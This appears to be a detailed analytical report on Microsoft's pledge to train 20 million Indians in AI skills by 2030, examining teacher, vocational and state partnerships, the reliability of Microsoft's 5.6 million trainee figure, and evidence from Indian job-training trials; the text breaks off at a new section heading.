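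CBSE made computational thinking and AI the theme of its own teacher training for 2026–27 and planned one-day workshops, half-day expert talks and educational broadcasts. The board's presentation does not mention Microsoft. A one-day workshop counts as six hours of professional development, while the ISTE+ASCD courses take 15 hours. Since Microsoft's deadline is 2030, many teachers will have taught the new curriculum for several years before they take a Microsoft course, if they ever do.

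### The start in Delhi's CM Shri schools

Microsoft chose to start with Delhi's CM Shri schools and said all 75 would adopt the programme. These are government schools the Delhi administration is developing as "Centres of Excellence", with modern buildings, digital equipment and career guidance. India TV (2026) and The Tribune reported that three days before Microsoft's launch, Pradhan and Delhi's chief minister, Rekha Gupta, opened one at Sarojini Nagar and laid foundation stones for 75 more projects. Classes were already running at some CM Shri schools, including the one at Pandara Road where Smith spoke, but much of the building work evidently still had to be done.

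The only description of what their teachers do with Copilot comes from a weak source, an exam-coaching site's summary of what appears to be a newspaper report. SuperKalam's *Microsoft to train 20 lakh teachers in AI by 2030, launches initiative* reports that teachers use Copilot to make posters, infographics and presentations, and use AI tools to find gaps in students' learning and write revised tests. If this is accurate, AI mostly helps teachers with preparation and marking, and the students may not use it themselves.

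Even with 100 teachers each, the schools would have only 7,500, or less than 0.4% of the national total of two million. Delhi is also giving them better equipment than most government schools have, so a course that works there could still fail in a rural school with one shared computer and an unreliable connection.

The schools also have sources of AI training besides Microsoft. Delhi's education department signed three-year agreements for four local universities to provide free mentoring, curriculum help and laboratory access from June 2026, according to The Tribune's *Delhi Govt partners with four institutions for AI, robotics training*. Separately, the city's teacher-training council planned a two-day course for 100 computer science teachers from 50 government schools, according to Careers360's *Delhi school teachers to get hands-on training in AI-mediated classrooms*.

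### Microsoft courses in textbooks

Microsoft also reaches schools through publishers. Macmillan Education India signed an agreement with Microsoft in 2024, before Elevate for Educators existed. It has since published AI textbooks for Classes 9 and 10 that follow CBSE's optional AI course, with Microsoft courses matched to the syllabus. In a press release published by The Week, *Empowering Educators Enabling Students Macmillan Education India Partners with Microsoft Elevate India*, Macmillan described the books as "powered by Copilot" but did not explain how students would use Copilot with them.

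Macmillan said it had shared Microsoft's courses with more than 10,000 schools and "built awareness around AI" among more than 15,000 educators through webinars and online courses. That is about 1.5 educators per school, while Microsoft now needs ten per institution. Some of these educators may only have watched a webinar. Macmillan also offers customised training at selected schools that are customers of its own coding programme.

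The textbooks may soon compete with official ones, as NCERT is writing its own AI textbooks for Classes 9 to 12. Microsoft's influence on what older students learn will depend partly on whether schools prefer NCERT's books. NCERT is one of Microsoft's partners, so the company could still contribute to those books, but neither has announced that it will.

### Agreements and teachers' accounts since February

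Microsoft wrote in its launch statement that the programme "will be delivered in partnership with" the public bodies, but did not mention a signed agreement with any of them. Several states have since planned AI training in schools, mostly with other organisations.

Microsoft's closest thing to a state partnership is in Bihar. In September 2026 Bihar's chief minister, Samrat Choudhary, said the state would build an AI "ecosystem" with Microsoft, Google and the Indian company Sarvam AI. However, the teacher-training agreement he announced was with Google, according to Free Press Journal's *Bihar Finalises Google MoU To Train Teachers In AI* (2026). He mentioned similar agreements with other organisations but did not name them, so Microsoft may have one.

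In the same week, Assam signed agreements on AI in schools with six organisations, none of them Microsoft. Careers360's *Assam govt signs MoUs with 6 organisations for introducing AI* (2026) reports that one of these, with IIT Madras and Bodhan AI, is meant to train about 100,000 teachers by May 2027. Maharashtra chose Google to train more than 400,000, according to News On AIR's *Maharashtra signs Letter of Intent with Google for digital technology training* (2026). Teachers in these states could still take Microsoft's courses, but they would have to fit them in alongside the training their employer has arranged.

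None of this coverage includes accounts from Indian teachers who have taken part in Elevate for Educators. The closest is a quotation in Jauhari's slides from Parimala H.V., a government primary school teacher, who thought Microsoft's lesson-planning tool Shiksha copilot "could be very useful for new teachers". Microsoft chose the comment for its own presentation, and it is about the tool rather than the training.

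Dylan Kane, a mathematics teacher in Colorado interviewed by Langreo (2026) in *Microsoft Joins Other Companies in Trying to Fill AI Training Gap*, was more sceptical. Kane could see why company-run communities appeal to teachers, who often feel isolated and may get no training from their schools. But Kane did not feel any need for the skills Microsoft was offering and doubted that more technology would help students who were behind and unmotivated. Teachers in India work in very different conditions, and some may want this training. Microsoft needs two million of them to take it, either by choice or because state governments require it.

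## How are jobseekers, officials and other workers to be trained?

Outside schools, Microsoft relies largely on vocational institutes, government departments, nonprofits and other companies to reach learners. Microsoft says that by June 2026 it had 40 partnerships with governments and customers in India and had created 23 AI credentials with the government. The courses last from one day to a year, and the longest has places for only a few hundred people.

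### Three levels of course

Microsoft sorts its Indian courses into foundational skills, applied AI and advanced AI development. The table gives one course for each level. Microsoft puts training for officials at the applied level, while the other two placements are inferred from what the courses teach.

| Level | Example | Who runs it | Length | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational skills | AI Skills Yatra | Microsoft, online | At the learner's own pace | Simple lessons on AI, practice with Copilot, optional tests |
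| Applied AI | Digital skills course for officials in Uttar Pradesh | AISECT, a social enterprise | One day | AI for office work, productivity software, cybersecurity |
| Advanced AI development | AI Programming Assistant | National Skill Training Institutes, with the Edunet Foundation | 1,600 hours over 12 months | Python, machine learning, computer vision, generative AI |

The AI Skills Yatra ("yatra" means journey) is a collection of lessons, exercises and tests that people can join or leave at any point. One exercise is a Microsoft contest in which people use Copilot Chat on a phone or laptop to make a picture of India's future with AI. The tests go up to professional certifications.

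The applied course is designed for a particular job, but it is also fairly basic and requires no earlier knowledge. According to Chen, officials learned to use ChatGPT and the versions of Copilot built into Word, Excel and PowerPoint, mostly for drafting letters and documents. The trainer, Ateet Dixit, had to start from the beginning because some officials did not know what AI was.

### Vocational students and jobseekers

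Microsoft runs the AI Programming Assistant course with the Directorate General of Training, the central government body for vocational training. Students take it at National Skill Training Institutes, which the directorate controls directly. They start with computer basics, move on to programming, databases and several branches of AI, and then build their own project. They also study two Microsoft products, Power BI and Copilot. The Edunet Foundation, an organisation founded in 2015 that trains young people in digital skills, delivers the course. Neither Edunet nor Microsoft has a say in admissions, according to Edunet Foundation's *About Course*.

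The course has shrunk since it began. The Directorate General of Training's *AI CTS Course Brochure* (2024) advertised more than 450 places at 19 institutes. Its *AI Programming Assistant Course* (2026) advertised just over 300 at 25 institutes, so the average fell from about 24 students per institute to about 12. In November 2025 Microsoft reported that the institute in Calicut had nearly twice as many applicants as places, so demand was not lacking everywhere. At 300 students a year, the course would train 1,500 people in five years, or fewer than one in 10,000 of the 20 million.

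Most vocational students will get much shorter training. Microsoft's SkillSaksham programme teaches office software and AI at Industrial Training Institutes (ITIs). According to the Ministry of Skill Development and Entrepreneurship's *Emerging Technologies and introduction of AIs will help reimagine ITIs* (2024), the programme had trained more than 8,500 students by August 2024, when the government announced an expansion to 200 ITIs and more than 10,000 students, or about 50 per institute. The ministry did not say how long the course lasts.

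Under a separate agreement with the directorate, Microsoft also offered courses in AI, cloud computing, web development and cybersecurity to nearly 6,000 students and 200 teaching staff. The staff could then teach what they had learned to their ITI students on computing courses.

Microsoft and the German software company SAP support AI Careers for Women, a programme for women in higher education that operates in eight states. Each "hub" college is linked to several "spoke" colleges. Women at a hub get 240 hours with an instructor and women at a spoke get 180, along with online lessons and practical projects, according to The CSR Universe's *AI Careers for Women initiative launches alliance to strengthen gender inclusion*. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, provides a fellowship. The news agency ANI put the goal at 20,000 learners.

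Microsoft and SAP also run TechSaksham, which introduces students to AI tools and programming languages such as Python and Java. Jui Shrikant Bidaye, a student in Pune whom Chen profiled, practised job interviews in the programme.

### The IndiaAI agreement

The most detailed national commitment for these groups is Microsoft's January 2025 agreement with IndiaAI. The government approved about 104 billion rupees over five years for the development of AI in India, according to Republic World's *Microsoft, IndiaAI join hands to train 5 lakh individuals on AI*. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI and Microsoft join hands to harness Artificial Intelligence’s potential* (2025), the official announcement, lists these goals for people and start-ups:

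- training 500,000 students, educators, developers, officials and women entrepreneurs by 2026
- setting up "AI Productivity Labs" in 20 national training centres across 10 states, to train 20,000 educators
- teaching foundational AI courses to 100,000 students in 200 ITIs
- equipping 100,000 "innovators and developers" through hackathons, community events and an AI marketplace
- giving up to 1,000 start-ups cloud credits, business resources and mentoring

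The announcement doesn't say whether the smaller groups are part of the 500,000. If they are, the educators, ITI students and developers make up 220,000 of that total, which leaves 280,000 people without a specific plan.

The deadline, "by 2026", means the end of December 2026 at the latest. Neither Microsoft nor IndiaAI appears to have published results for the agreement, so it is unclear how much they have delivered.

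Microsoft has very likely passed the agreement's overall target if anyone in the listed groups counts. It reported training 5.6 million people in 2025 alone, 11 times as many as the agreement requires. But the announcement describes training "in partnership with IndiaAI", and Microsoft has not said how many of the 5.6 million were trained that way.

The ITI goal is harder because reaching 100,000 students in 200 ITIs requires an average of 500 per institute, ten times the average in the 2024 SkillSaksham plan. The labs are easier to verify than a headcount, since each should be in a known building. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it "establishes" the labs, though they were then only a plan. In November 2025 the skills minister said that work with companies was helping to set up AI labs at vocational institutes, but Microsoft's account doesn't include a number.

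### Government officials

Microsoft's training for central government staff grew out of the 2022 agreement to improve the computer literacy of nearly 2.5 million officials. It was to cover staff from clerks to deputy secretaries, who would study online at their own pace, according to Telangana Today.

iGOT Karmayogi, the government's online training platform, now offers officials Microsoft modules on AI, cybersecurity, project management and Power BI alongside the lessons on Word and Excel. The Capacity Building Commission reported 214,000 course completions, but that figure covers all these subjects together and doesn't show how many officials learned anything about AI.

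State governments arrange their own training, and the amount varies widely. The Uttar Pradesh course takes one day. Andhra Pradesh planned to give 50,000 people 100 hours of AI training each to improve public services.

### Agreements with state governments

Microsoft says it works with more than 16 central and state governments in India. Its March 2025 agreement with Andhra Pradesh is unusually specific. Nara Lokesh, the state's education and technology minister, said Microsoft would train more than 200,000 young people in one year. ThePrint's *Andhra partners with Microsoft to equip 2 lakh youth with AI skills* (2025) gives the breakdown.

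| Group | Number | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Students at 50 rural engineering colleges | 10,000 | AI and cloud computing |
| Teachers | 500 | AI and cloud computing |
| Students at 30 ITIs | 30,000 | AI and digital productivity |
| Young people, linked to a scheme called Passport to Earning 2.0 | 40,000 | AI skills |
| People trained with the central labour ministry | 20,000 | Not specified |
| People trained to improve public services, including officials | 50,000 | 100 hours of AI training |
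| Other staff | 20,000 | Online courses, workshops and webinars |

These groups add up to 170,500, about 30,000 fewer than the minister promised. At least some of the trainees are government employees rather than "youth". The state's skill development corporation agreed to provide the premises, so Microsoft does not bear the whole cost.

Some of these people could count towards more than one agreement. For instance, if the 30 ITIs are among the 200 in the IndiaAI plan, Andhra Pradesh would supply 30% of that plan's ITI students. The state's one-year period ended in March 2026, but Microsoft publishes its progress only for India as a whole, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 200,000 it trained.

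In November 2024 Microsoft agreed to train 10,000 young people a year in advanced technology under Karnataka's skilling scheme, Nipuna Karnataka. Intel agreed to train twice as many. The scheme aimed to train 100,000 people in 2025 and find jobs for 70% of them, according to Deccan Herald's *K'taka ropes in global giants for its skilling scheme*. The state had approved 1 billion rupees for the scheme, which would come to 10,000 rupees (roughly $110) per person if it were all spent on the first 100,000 people.

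Uttar Pradesh chose a larger target and a cheaper method. Its AI Pragya campaign aims to train 1 million people in AI, data analysis and cybersecurity, with a focus on rural areas. Microsoft is one of several trainers, along with Intel, HCL, Amazon, Google and the Wadhwani Foundation, a nonprofit. The training is online and in person, and district magistrates, the senior local officials, monitor it, according to the foundation's *AI Pragya*. The campaign has no budget of its own and depends on government departments and companies' social spending. This is its biggest challenge, according to another article on the foundation's website.

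Training one million young people under the AI Pragya program was still a target in March 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Yogi Govt Targets 1 Million Youth Training Under AI Pragya Program*. Several companies are involved, so it will be hard to work out Microsoft's share from the program's total unless the state also publishes figures for each company.

### People reached through nonprofits

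Nonprofits can often reach people who are not in college or government employment. Microsoft has listed the Nasscom Foundation, Anudip and Edunet among its Indian partners. Anudip has trained more than 500,000 young people from low-income families in digital and workplace skills, according to NITI Aayog's *Training Over 500,000 Youth for India's Digital Workforce* (2026). That total covers Anudip's work in general and does not show how many people learned about AI or took part in a Microsoft programme, so it can't be used to check Microsoft's count.

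Two newer plans are for more specific groups. Microsoft and the nonprofit 1M1B are to open five centres, in Bengaluru, Noida, Lucknow, Shillong and Hyderabad, where students use AI and government data to work on climate problems. The two organisations aim to "engage" 20,000 young people in 2026 and eventually 100,000, according to Outlook India's *1M1B And Microsoft Partner With MeitY Startup Hub*. "Engaged" is Microsoft's widest category of learner, so the 20,000 may not all complete a course.

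The other plan is to train 30,000 rural women who belong to self-help groups, small village groups that save and borrow together. Microsoft's partners are Frontier Markets and Saral Jeevan, according to Sankalp Forum's *Microsoft, Frontier Markets & Saral Jeevan join hands*.

Microsoft also counts people with disabilities among its trainees. Venkatesh Deshpande, who is blind, works for Vision Empower, a nonprofit that supports more than 140 schools for students with disabilities in 14 states. Deshpande uses AI to prepare lesson plans for the schools' teachers and to translate computing terms into Kannada, the main language of Karnataka.

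Nonprofit staff can also be trainees. *Empowering the nonprofit sector to meet tomorrow’s challenges* (2026) describes Elevate for Changemakers, a worldwide programme that Microsoft launched in March 2026 to offer AI credentials to nonprofit leaders. Microsoft also publishes a toolkit for AI trainers in any country. One of its courses takes 165 minutes and shows trainers how to use AI in their teaching. Short courses like this let a nonprofit start teaching quickly, but a trainer who has taken nothing else may struggle with questions beyond the material.

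### Software developers

Microsoft says it trains developers in "strategic industries" through government bodies and other institutions, but it has published less about these courses than about its beginner courses. The IndiaAI agreement aims to "equip" 100,000 innovators and developers, which may not mean training them, since hackathons and an online marketplace mostly help people who can already program.

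In January 2025 Microsoft began a three-year partnership with upGrad, an Indian online education company, and the two will jointly certify upGrad's learners in AI. They aim to reach 1 million people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, from students to mid-career professionals, according to AI Spectrum India's *Microsoft announces $3 billion AI and cloud investment in India*. Many of these learners will not be developers. It is unclear whether Microsoft counts upGrad's learners towards its own target.

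Microsoft's plans with upGrad, IndiaAI, Andhra Pradesh and 1M1B add up to 1.8 million people, a tenth of the 18 million places outside the teacher programme, assuming nobody is counted in two of them. Microsoft would have to reach most of the others through open online courses, less publicised partnerships, or agreements it has yet to make.

### Small businesses

In November 2026 Microsoft presented a programme to help 3,000 small firms use AI. Its partner is the Samhita-Collective Good Foundation (Samhita-CGF), and the firms are in Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka, Maharashtra and the Delhi region. About 6,000 people are taking part. The training lasts 60 days and covers different parts of a business, according to Webindia123's *Microsoft India and Samhita-CGF launch multilingual AI chatbot for small businesses* (2026), which does not give the number of hours.

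After the training, the firms can ask a chatbot for help in regional languages. Microsoft and Samhita-CGF plan to offer the chatbot to small firms across India but have not set a date. They will also write a guide for business associations and government bodies, based on what the participants learned.

The chatbot partly addresses a criticism that Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at the government think tank NITI Aayog, had made in February. She objected to companies "doing one-shot skilling, and then moving away", and said small firms need continuing, hands-on support, according to Asianet Newsable's *India's MSMEs need hands-on support for AI adoption*. The chatbot remains available after a trainer leaves, but an owner still has to know what to ask. It also can't visit a workshop and see that the stock records are on paper.

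In the same week, LinkedIn and the nonprofit Wadhwani AI began a slower programme. It will train 2,000 small entrepreneurs in north-east India over 12 months, including people who work in handloom weaving, handicrafts and tourism, according to Rediff's *Empowering Northeast Entrepreneurs* (2026). These trainees may not count towards the 20 million, since Microsoft Elevate runs the training for that target. In any case, the two programmes together have only 8,000 participants.

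### Why the 310 million informal workers are not trainees

Under Microsoft's plans for India, 310 million informal workers are supposed to benefit from AI on e-Shram and the National Career Service. That is more than 15 times the number of people Microsoft has pledged to train, but it has not promised these workers any training.

Rather than training informal workers directly, Microsoft is adding AI to two government platforms they may already use, e-Shram and the National Career Service. e-Shram, for example, connects them to 18 welfare schemes. Microsoft explained in December 2025 that the AI matches people to jobs, drafts résumés, predicts which skills employers will want and lets both platforms work in several languages. A construction worker who receives a job suggestion this way has used AI but has not learned an AI skill.

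The 310 million figure also counts people who could benefit, many of whom may never use the new features. Those who do may gain more from a good job match than from a short course, so the work could be valuable even though it is not training.

The platforms could still add people to the 20 million. If a worker learned from the National Career Service that local employers wanted spreadsheet skills, and then completed a Microsoft course that covered AI and spreadsheets, Microsoft could reasonably count that person. Microsoft named "digital public platforms" among the partners for its training target but has not described how they would direct workers to a course.

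### Who is hard to reach?

The best training has the strictest entry conditions. The AI Programming Assistant course takes 12 months in a classroom, and students must have passed the Class 10 examination, know some English and be willing to move for work. These requirements rule out many people who left school early, and anyone who can't go a year without full-time earnings.

Vocational institutes in general reach few people. According to government figures that Microsoft cited, 4.4% of Indians aged 15 to 29 have formal vocational or technical training, while 16.6% learned a trade informally. Someone who learned tailoring from a relative will not come across a course at an ITI.

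Language is a bigger obstacle in some programmes than in others. Rural learners in AI Pragya mostly take basic courses in their own languages, and small firms can use the Samhita-CGF chatbot in theirs. But the AI Skills Yatra page is in English apart from a few Hindi names, so a beginner who reads only Telugu or Marathi would need help even to choose a lesson.

Devices limit what people can learn as well as who can take part. A learner can try Copilot Chat on a phone, but learning Python or practising with large spreadsheets is much easier on a computer. Colleges and training institutes can provide computers during a course. People who study at home with a shared phone are likely to stay at the foundational level, whatever their ability.

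Microsoft has made more effort to include women than it has for most other groups. At least half the places on the AI Programming Assistant course are for women, and women made up 65% of the people Microsoft reported training in 2024. AI Careers for Women is mainly for women already in college. The clearest commitment to village women who are not in college is the plan for 30,000 members of self-help groups. The condition about moving for work may put off women whose families expect them to stay nearby.

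Distance is also an obstacle to training, particularly in the north-east. None of the 25 institutes that advertised the AI Programming Assistant course in 2026 is in that region. Florence Kiki, a graduate of the course whom Microsoft profiled, is from Wokha in Nagaland but had to study in Kolkata, and now works there.

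## How many people have been trained, and is the target within reach?

In December 2025 Microsoft said it had trained 5.6 million people in India since January. That is 28% of the 20 million target, or 56% of the old target of 10 million, which is still on Microsoft's web page about its social programmes in India. The company could reach 20 million by the end of 2030 at less than half the speed it reported for 2025. However, it was still giving the same total in August 2026, and it is unclear what a person must do to count as trained.

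### The 5.6 million figure

Microsoft gave the figure in a November 2025 feature about the AI Programming Assistant course. That year-long course had trained just over 350 students, about one in 16,000 of the total, so the feature provides very little information about what the other trainees learned.

Microsoft has kept using the number since then, including in August 2026, when it announced that its new group of data centres in Hyderabad had opened (Microsoft, 2026). The period the number covers has changed several times.

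| Date | Source | Period given for the 5.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Microsoft (feature on vocational training) | Since the announcement in January 2025 |
| December 2025 | Microsoft (investment announcement) | Since January 2025 |
| 17 February 2026 | Smith and Crampton | "In 2025" |
| 20 February 2026 | Amanda Craig, quoted by Panda | "This year" |
| 6 August 2026 | Microsoft (Hyderabad announcement) | Since January 2025 |

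Staff most likely copied the number from one announcement to the next, because if it had been up to date each time, Microsoft would have trained nobody between November 2025 and August 2026. The August announcement also repeated December's figure for people helped into jobs or business opportunities, which supports this explanation.

The August statement is therefore a poor guide to how many people Microsoft had trained by then.

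### What do "engaged", "trained" and "credentialed" mean?

Microsoft has described learners in its programmes as engaged, as trained or as having earned a credential. These descriptions imply very different amounts of learning.

"Engaged" has been a very broad term. When Microsoft reported on its worldwide digital skills initiative in 2020, India Education Diary's *Microsoft, LinkedIn and GitHub reach 10 million engaged learners globally* used "engaged learners" in the headline and "reached" in the text for the same 10 million people. Microsoft's 2022 count of 7.3 million engaged learners in India combined people on LinkedIn, people on Microsoft's own training site and people taught by nonprofits, Pradhan reported. These counts might have included people who opened a free lesson and soon gave up.

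If Microsoft used "trained" loosely when it announced the 5.6 million, some of those people might have done no more than this.

"Trained" presumably means that a person finished something, but it is unclear whether that is a whole course, one lesson, a minimum number of hours or something else. The one-day course for officials in Uttar Pradesh probably counts, since Microsoft has used it as an example of its training.

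A credential should be the easiest of the three to check because the learner receives a certificate or badge, but it doesn't have to show much skill. For its worldwide goal of 20 million credentials, Microsoft accepts anything from "foundational fluency" to advanced technical training. If it uses the same definition in India, a badge for a beginner's course and a professional certification each count as one credential.

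Counting completions instead of enrolments can make the total much smaller. In the first year of Microsoft's online courses for central government officials, there were about 69 completions for every 100 enrolments. If the 5.6 million are people who enrolled in a course, and the same share finished, about 3.9 million completed it. The share could well be lower among people who study alone, without an employer who expects them to finish.

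### Does Microsoft count some people twice?

Like Microsoft's earlier totals, the 5.6 million may include some people more than once.

Suppose a teacher takes a course on using AI in the classroom and, a few months later, a course for jobseekers. Microsoft will count her twice if it simply adds up the numbers its partners send in. It can avoid this by matching names or email addresses.

If Microsoft counts many learners more than once, it could announce that it has met the target before training 20 million people. If it counted a fifth of them twice, for example, it would reach a total of 20 million after training about 16.7 million.

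Microsoft promised to equip 20 million people, which is a different measure from the number of courses completed. A person who moves on from a beginner's lesson to a longer course may gain more than two people who each take the beginner's lesson, but still counts as one person toward the target.

### How fast does Microsoft need to go?

When Microsoft set the target, it had 14.4 million people left to train and five years to do it, assuming that the 5.6 million already trained count toward the target and the deadline is the end of 2030. That comes to 2.9 million a year, or nearly 8,000 people a day. The rate Microsoft had just reported was much higher, at 6.7 million a year if the 5.6 million took "just 10 months" to train, as Telecom Live reported, or 5.6 million a year if the figure covers all of 2025. Even at 5.6 million a year, Microsoft would reach 20 million in mid-2028.

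A stricter standard would make the target harder to meet. The table shows the effect if only some of the 5.6 million met that standard. The 69% share is the completion rate from the officials' courses, and the two lower shares are only illustrations.

| Share of the 5.6 million who count | People counted by the end of 2025 | Yearly rate in 2025 | Needed per year from 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
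| All | 5.6 million | 5.6 to 6.7 million | 2.9 million |
| 69% | 3.9 million | 3.9 to 4.6 million | 3.2 million |
| Half | 2.8 million | 2.8 to 3.4 million | 3.4 million |
| A quarter | 1.4 million | 1.4 to 1.7 million | 3.7 million |

At its 2025 pace, Microsoft would therefore meet the target as long as somewhat more than half of the people it counted had done enough training. If only a quarter had, it would need to train people more than twice as fast.

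Microsoft hasn't said which count it will use to measure progress toward the target. The number of people trained is the most natural choice, because Microsoft gave that figure alongside the target when announcing it. Someone who opened a course and left could hardly be said to have been equipped with "essential AI skills". A credential would be better evidence of learning, but Microsoft asked for credentials only in its worldwide goal.

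Craig's deadline of "end of 2030" is the more generous reading of "by 2030". If Microsoft had to finish before 2030 began, it would need to train 3.6 million people a year, even if all of the 5.6 million counted toward the target.

Even if the count restarted from zero in December 2025, which is the less likely reading, Microsoft would need to train 4 million people a year until the end of 2030, which is below the rate it reported for 2025.

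### Has the training slowed down?

The 5.6 million figure doesn't show whether Microsoft kept up its pace after November 2025. If the August 2026 statement were an up-to-date count, Microsoft would have trained an average of about 3.5 million people a year since January 2025. It would need to train 3.3 million a year from August 2026 to the end of 2030, so it would be only just on course.

Ten months is also a short time from which to predict the next five years, and training may be seasonal. If Microsoft counts people only when they finish, a college course that runs from July to May would add all its graduates to the total at once.

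The numbers may well rise. Elevate for Educators began in India only in February 2026, and a single agreement with a large state could bring in hundreds of thousands of learners. Online courses can also grow quickly because each extra learner costs very little. But the first people trained were probably the easiest to reach, such as students with computers and good English. People who need a teacher, a borrowed device or a course in their own language will take more work to train.

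The target is within reach if most of the 5.6 million count toward it and Microsoft keeps training people at close to its reported 2025 pace. It is much less certain if each person has to complete a substantial course. The company could also nominally meet the target by relying more heavily on short online courses.

### Is the teacher programme on course?

Microsoft launched its teacher programme in India later, in February 2026, and promised to "skill" two million teachers by 2030. If it started from zero, it would need to train about 410,000 a year until the end of 2030, or more than 1,100 a day.

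The pace would have to be faster if every teacher needed the new credential, which Microsoft planned to introduce between May and July 2026. A July start would leave four and a half years, so about 440,000 teachers a year would have to earn it.

The membership scheme's worldwide membership in mid-2026 was only about a tenth of the number of teachers Microsoft needs to train in India each year. This doesn't show that the programme is behind, because "skill" could also include teachers who take other Microsoft courses without joining the scheme or earning a certificate.

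Microsoft could fall short of its goal for teachers and still reach 20 million people. If it trained only one million teachers, it would need to train an extra million students or jobseekers, or about 200,000 more a year.

### No outside audit

The 5.6 million figure comes from Microsoft, and no outside organisation appears to have audited it. Microsoft repeated the figure in August 2026 without explaining how it was calculated.

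An auditor could resolve much of the uncertainty with records and phone calls. Microsoft or its partners presumably hold enrolment lists, attendance records and the certificates they issued. By comparing these, an auditor could find out how many different people the total includes and what each had to do to be counted. The auditor could also call a few thousand of them, chosen at random, and ask whether they remember taking a course.

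Microsoft could answer the simplest questions by publishing the date of its latest count, its definition of "trained" and how it counts people who take several courses. It could also publish results for each partnership, as the Capacity Building Commission did for course enrolments and completions among government officials. State governments could then compare Microsoft's numbers with their own records.

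## Does this kind of training change people's work or teaching?

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of ADVANTA(I)GE India, so there is no good evidence on whether it changes what people earn or how they teach. Studies of similar training suggest that even a short course can help people use AI better, but they give much less reason to expect new jobs, higher pay or better exam results.

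### Microsoft's figures on jobs

In December 2025 Microsoft said its training had "enabled over 125,000 individuals with jobs or entrepreneurial opportunities", about 2% of the 5.6 million people it then counted as trained. On its progress page, with data up to 30 June 2026, Microsoft counted 115,000 learners with jobs and "enhanced livelihoods", also about 2% of the 5.42 million it listed as trained.

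A running total should not fall, so the two figures probably cover different periods or use different definitions. Microsoft doesn't explain the change or define "enabled", which could cover both a graduate who got a first job and a shopkeeper who now sells slightly more.

The figures don't show that the training works, because some of these people would have found work anyway. Suppose 1,000 jobseekers take a course and 300 of them have a job a year later. If 280 out of 1,000 similar people who didn't take the course also have a job, then only about 20 people have one because of the course. Microsoft hasn't published job figures for a similar group of people who didn't take its training.

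The 2% figure doesn't show that the training fails either, since many trainees weren't looking for work. Of the 4.08 million people who had earned a credential by June 2026, 1.83 million were students and 807,000 were government officials. The people most likely to be seeking jobs were the 1.06 million learners Microsoft reached through civil society partners. If all 115,000 successes came from that group, about 11% of the group would have succeeded.

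The ratio depends heavily on who takes part. In about 2016, Microsoft reported that an older programme, YouthSpark, had trained more than 25,000 young people in India in a year and that about 13,000 had been placed in jobs. That is just over half, or roughly 25 times the current share. A decline in the quality of training surely can't explain the whole difference, since Microsoft now reaches many more people who already have a job or are still at school.

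### Lessons from India's main skills scheme

The Indian government has trained people on a similar scale through Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), its main short-term skills scheme. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national auditor, examined the first three phases, from 2015 to 2022, in *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025). The scheme's short courses lasted 200 to 600 hours and were for unemployed people and school or college dropouts. These courses and special projects for particular places and groups led to 5.6 million certificates, and 41% of the people who earned one were placed in a job.

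| Phase | People certified after training | People placed in jobs | Share placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.33 million | 223,000 | 17% |
| Second | 4.04 million | 2.06 million | 51% |
| Third | 245,000 | 33,000 | 13% |
| All three | 5.61 million | 2.32 million | 41% |

Results also varied widely between states. In the part of the scheme that states ran themselves, Assam placed 49% of the people it certified and Rajasthan placed 0.7%. The skills ministry blamed economic uncertainty after Covid-19. But in 2022 it had told the body running the scheme that the main problem was choosing occupations without checking what employers needed.

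Some of the reported placements never happened. Training providers received the last part of their fee only when trainees found work, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. In Kerala, two providers said three companies had hired 49 trainees, but when the auditor checked with the companies, it found they had hired only five. The state recovered the money and blacklisted both providers. Microsoft also relies on partners to train people, and it hasn't said whether anyone checks the job figures they report.

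The scheme's 41% isn't fairly comparable with Microsoft's 2%, because PMKVY trained people for specific occupations and even its shortest courses were far longer than a day of AI training. The scheme is more useful as a warning about large targets. In June 2018 its steering committee found that it couldn't afford the training it had planned. It cut the main training target from 3.95 million people to about 3 million, and raised the target for certifying skills people already had from 4 million to 6.8 million. Those certificates cost less and involved no skills training. The ministry told the auditor that it later raised the training target again, but the scheme still issued 28% more of the cheaper certificates than originally planned. Microsoft could also be tempted to meet its target by replacing training with something cheaper.

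### Trials of job training in India

Placement rates, like Microsoft's job figures, don't show what would have happened without the training. Studies with a comparison group give better evidence. Barua, Joshi and Singh (2022), in *Short Run Effects of Skill Training for the Unemployed Youth in India*, compared trainees with other people who had registered for a government training and placement programme in four states. They found a large increase in paid employment, at least in the short run. The people who went ahead with the training may have been keener to work, and statistical methods can only partly correct for that.

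A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the training at random. *Learning and Earning*, from the International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation, describes a trial in which women from low-income households could take a subsidised vocational course. The women who took part were more likely to have a job, worked longer hours and earned more, and these gains lasted into the medium term.

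A more recent trial is closer to Microsoft's work because it tested digital skills separately. Afridi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Skilling*, recruited 1,956 women in Delhi and Bangalore who had applied for training in beauty work. They divided the women at random into three groups:

- The first group got no training.
- The second could take a five-month course, with 189 hours of classes followed by three months of practice in a salon.
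- The third could take the same course plus another 76 hours, of which 28 covered digital skills such as using social media for work. The rest covered communication, personal finance and other general skills.

When the researchers interviewed the women again about ten months after the training began, the standard course had made no significant difference to whether they had a job. Women who took it also became less satisfied on several measures and less confident in their skills, perhaps because they had expected more from it.

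The longer course did somewhat better. It raised the share of women who were self-employed by 3.8 percentage points, from about 10% to almost 14%, though it didn't significantly raise overall employment compared with no training. Women offered this course also earned 1,071 rupees (about $12) more from beauty work over three months. Only half of them enrolled in the extra classes, so the effect on those who attended was probably larger. Afridi and colleagues think the digital lessons produced the gains, since the women used social media more for business but did not become more confident.

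This is encouraging for Microsoft, which could offer 28 hours of digital training to many people. But these women were also learning a trade and had a clear use for what they learned. A jobseeker who takes only a short online introduction to AI does not learn a trade or gain work experience. Of Microsoft's programmes, AI Careers for Women is closest in length, though it is for college students.

J-PAL's *Improving Youth Employment with Job Information during Vocational Training in India* describes another trial, with 2,488 unemployed young people from rural Bihar and Jharkhand. Those who attended two extra sessions about the jobs they could expect after the course were 18% more likely to stay in the jobs they got, apparently because trainees with unrealistic hopes left before they were placed. Microsoft's partners could easily and cheaply add a session like this to courses at Industrial Training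 Institutes.

### What do people learn from a short AI course?

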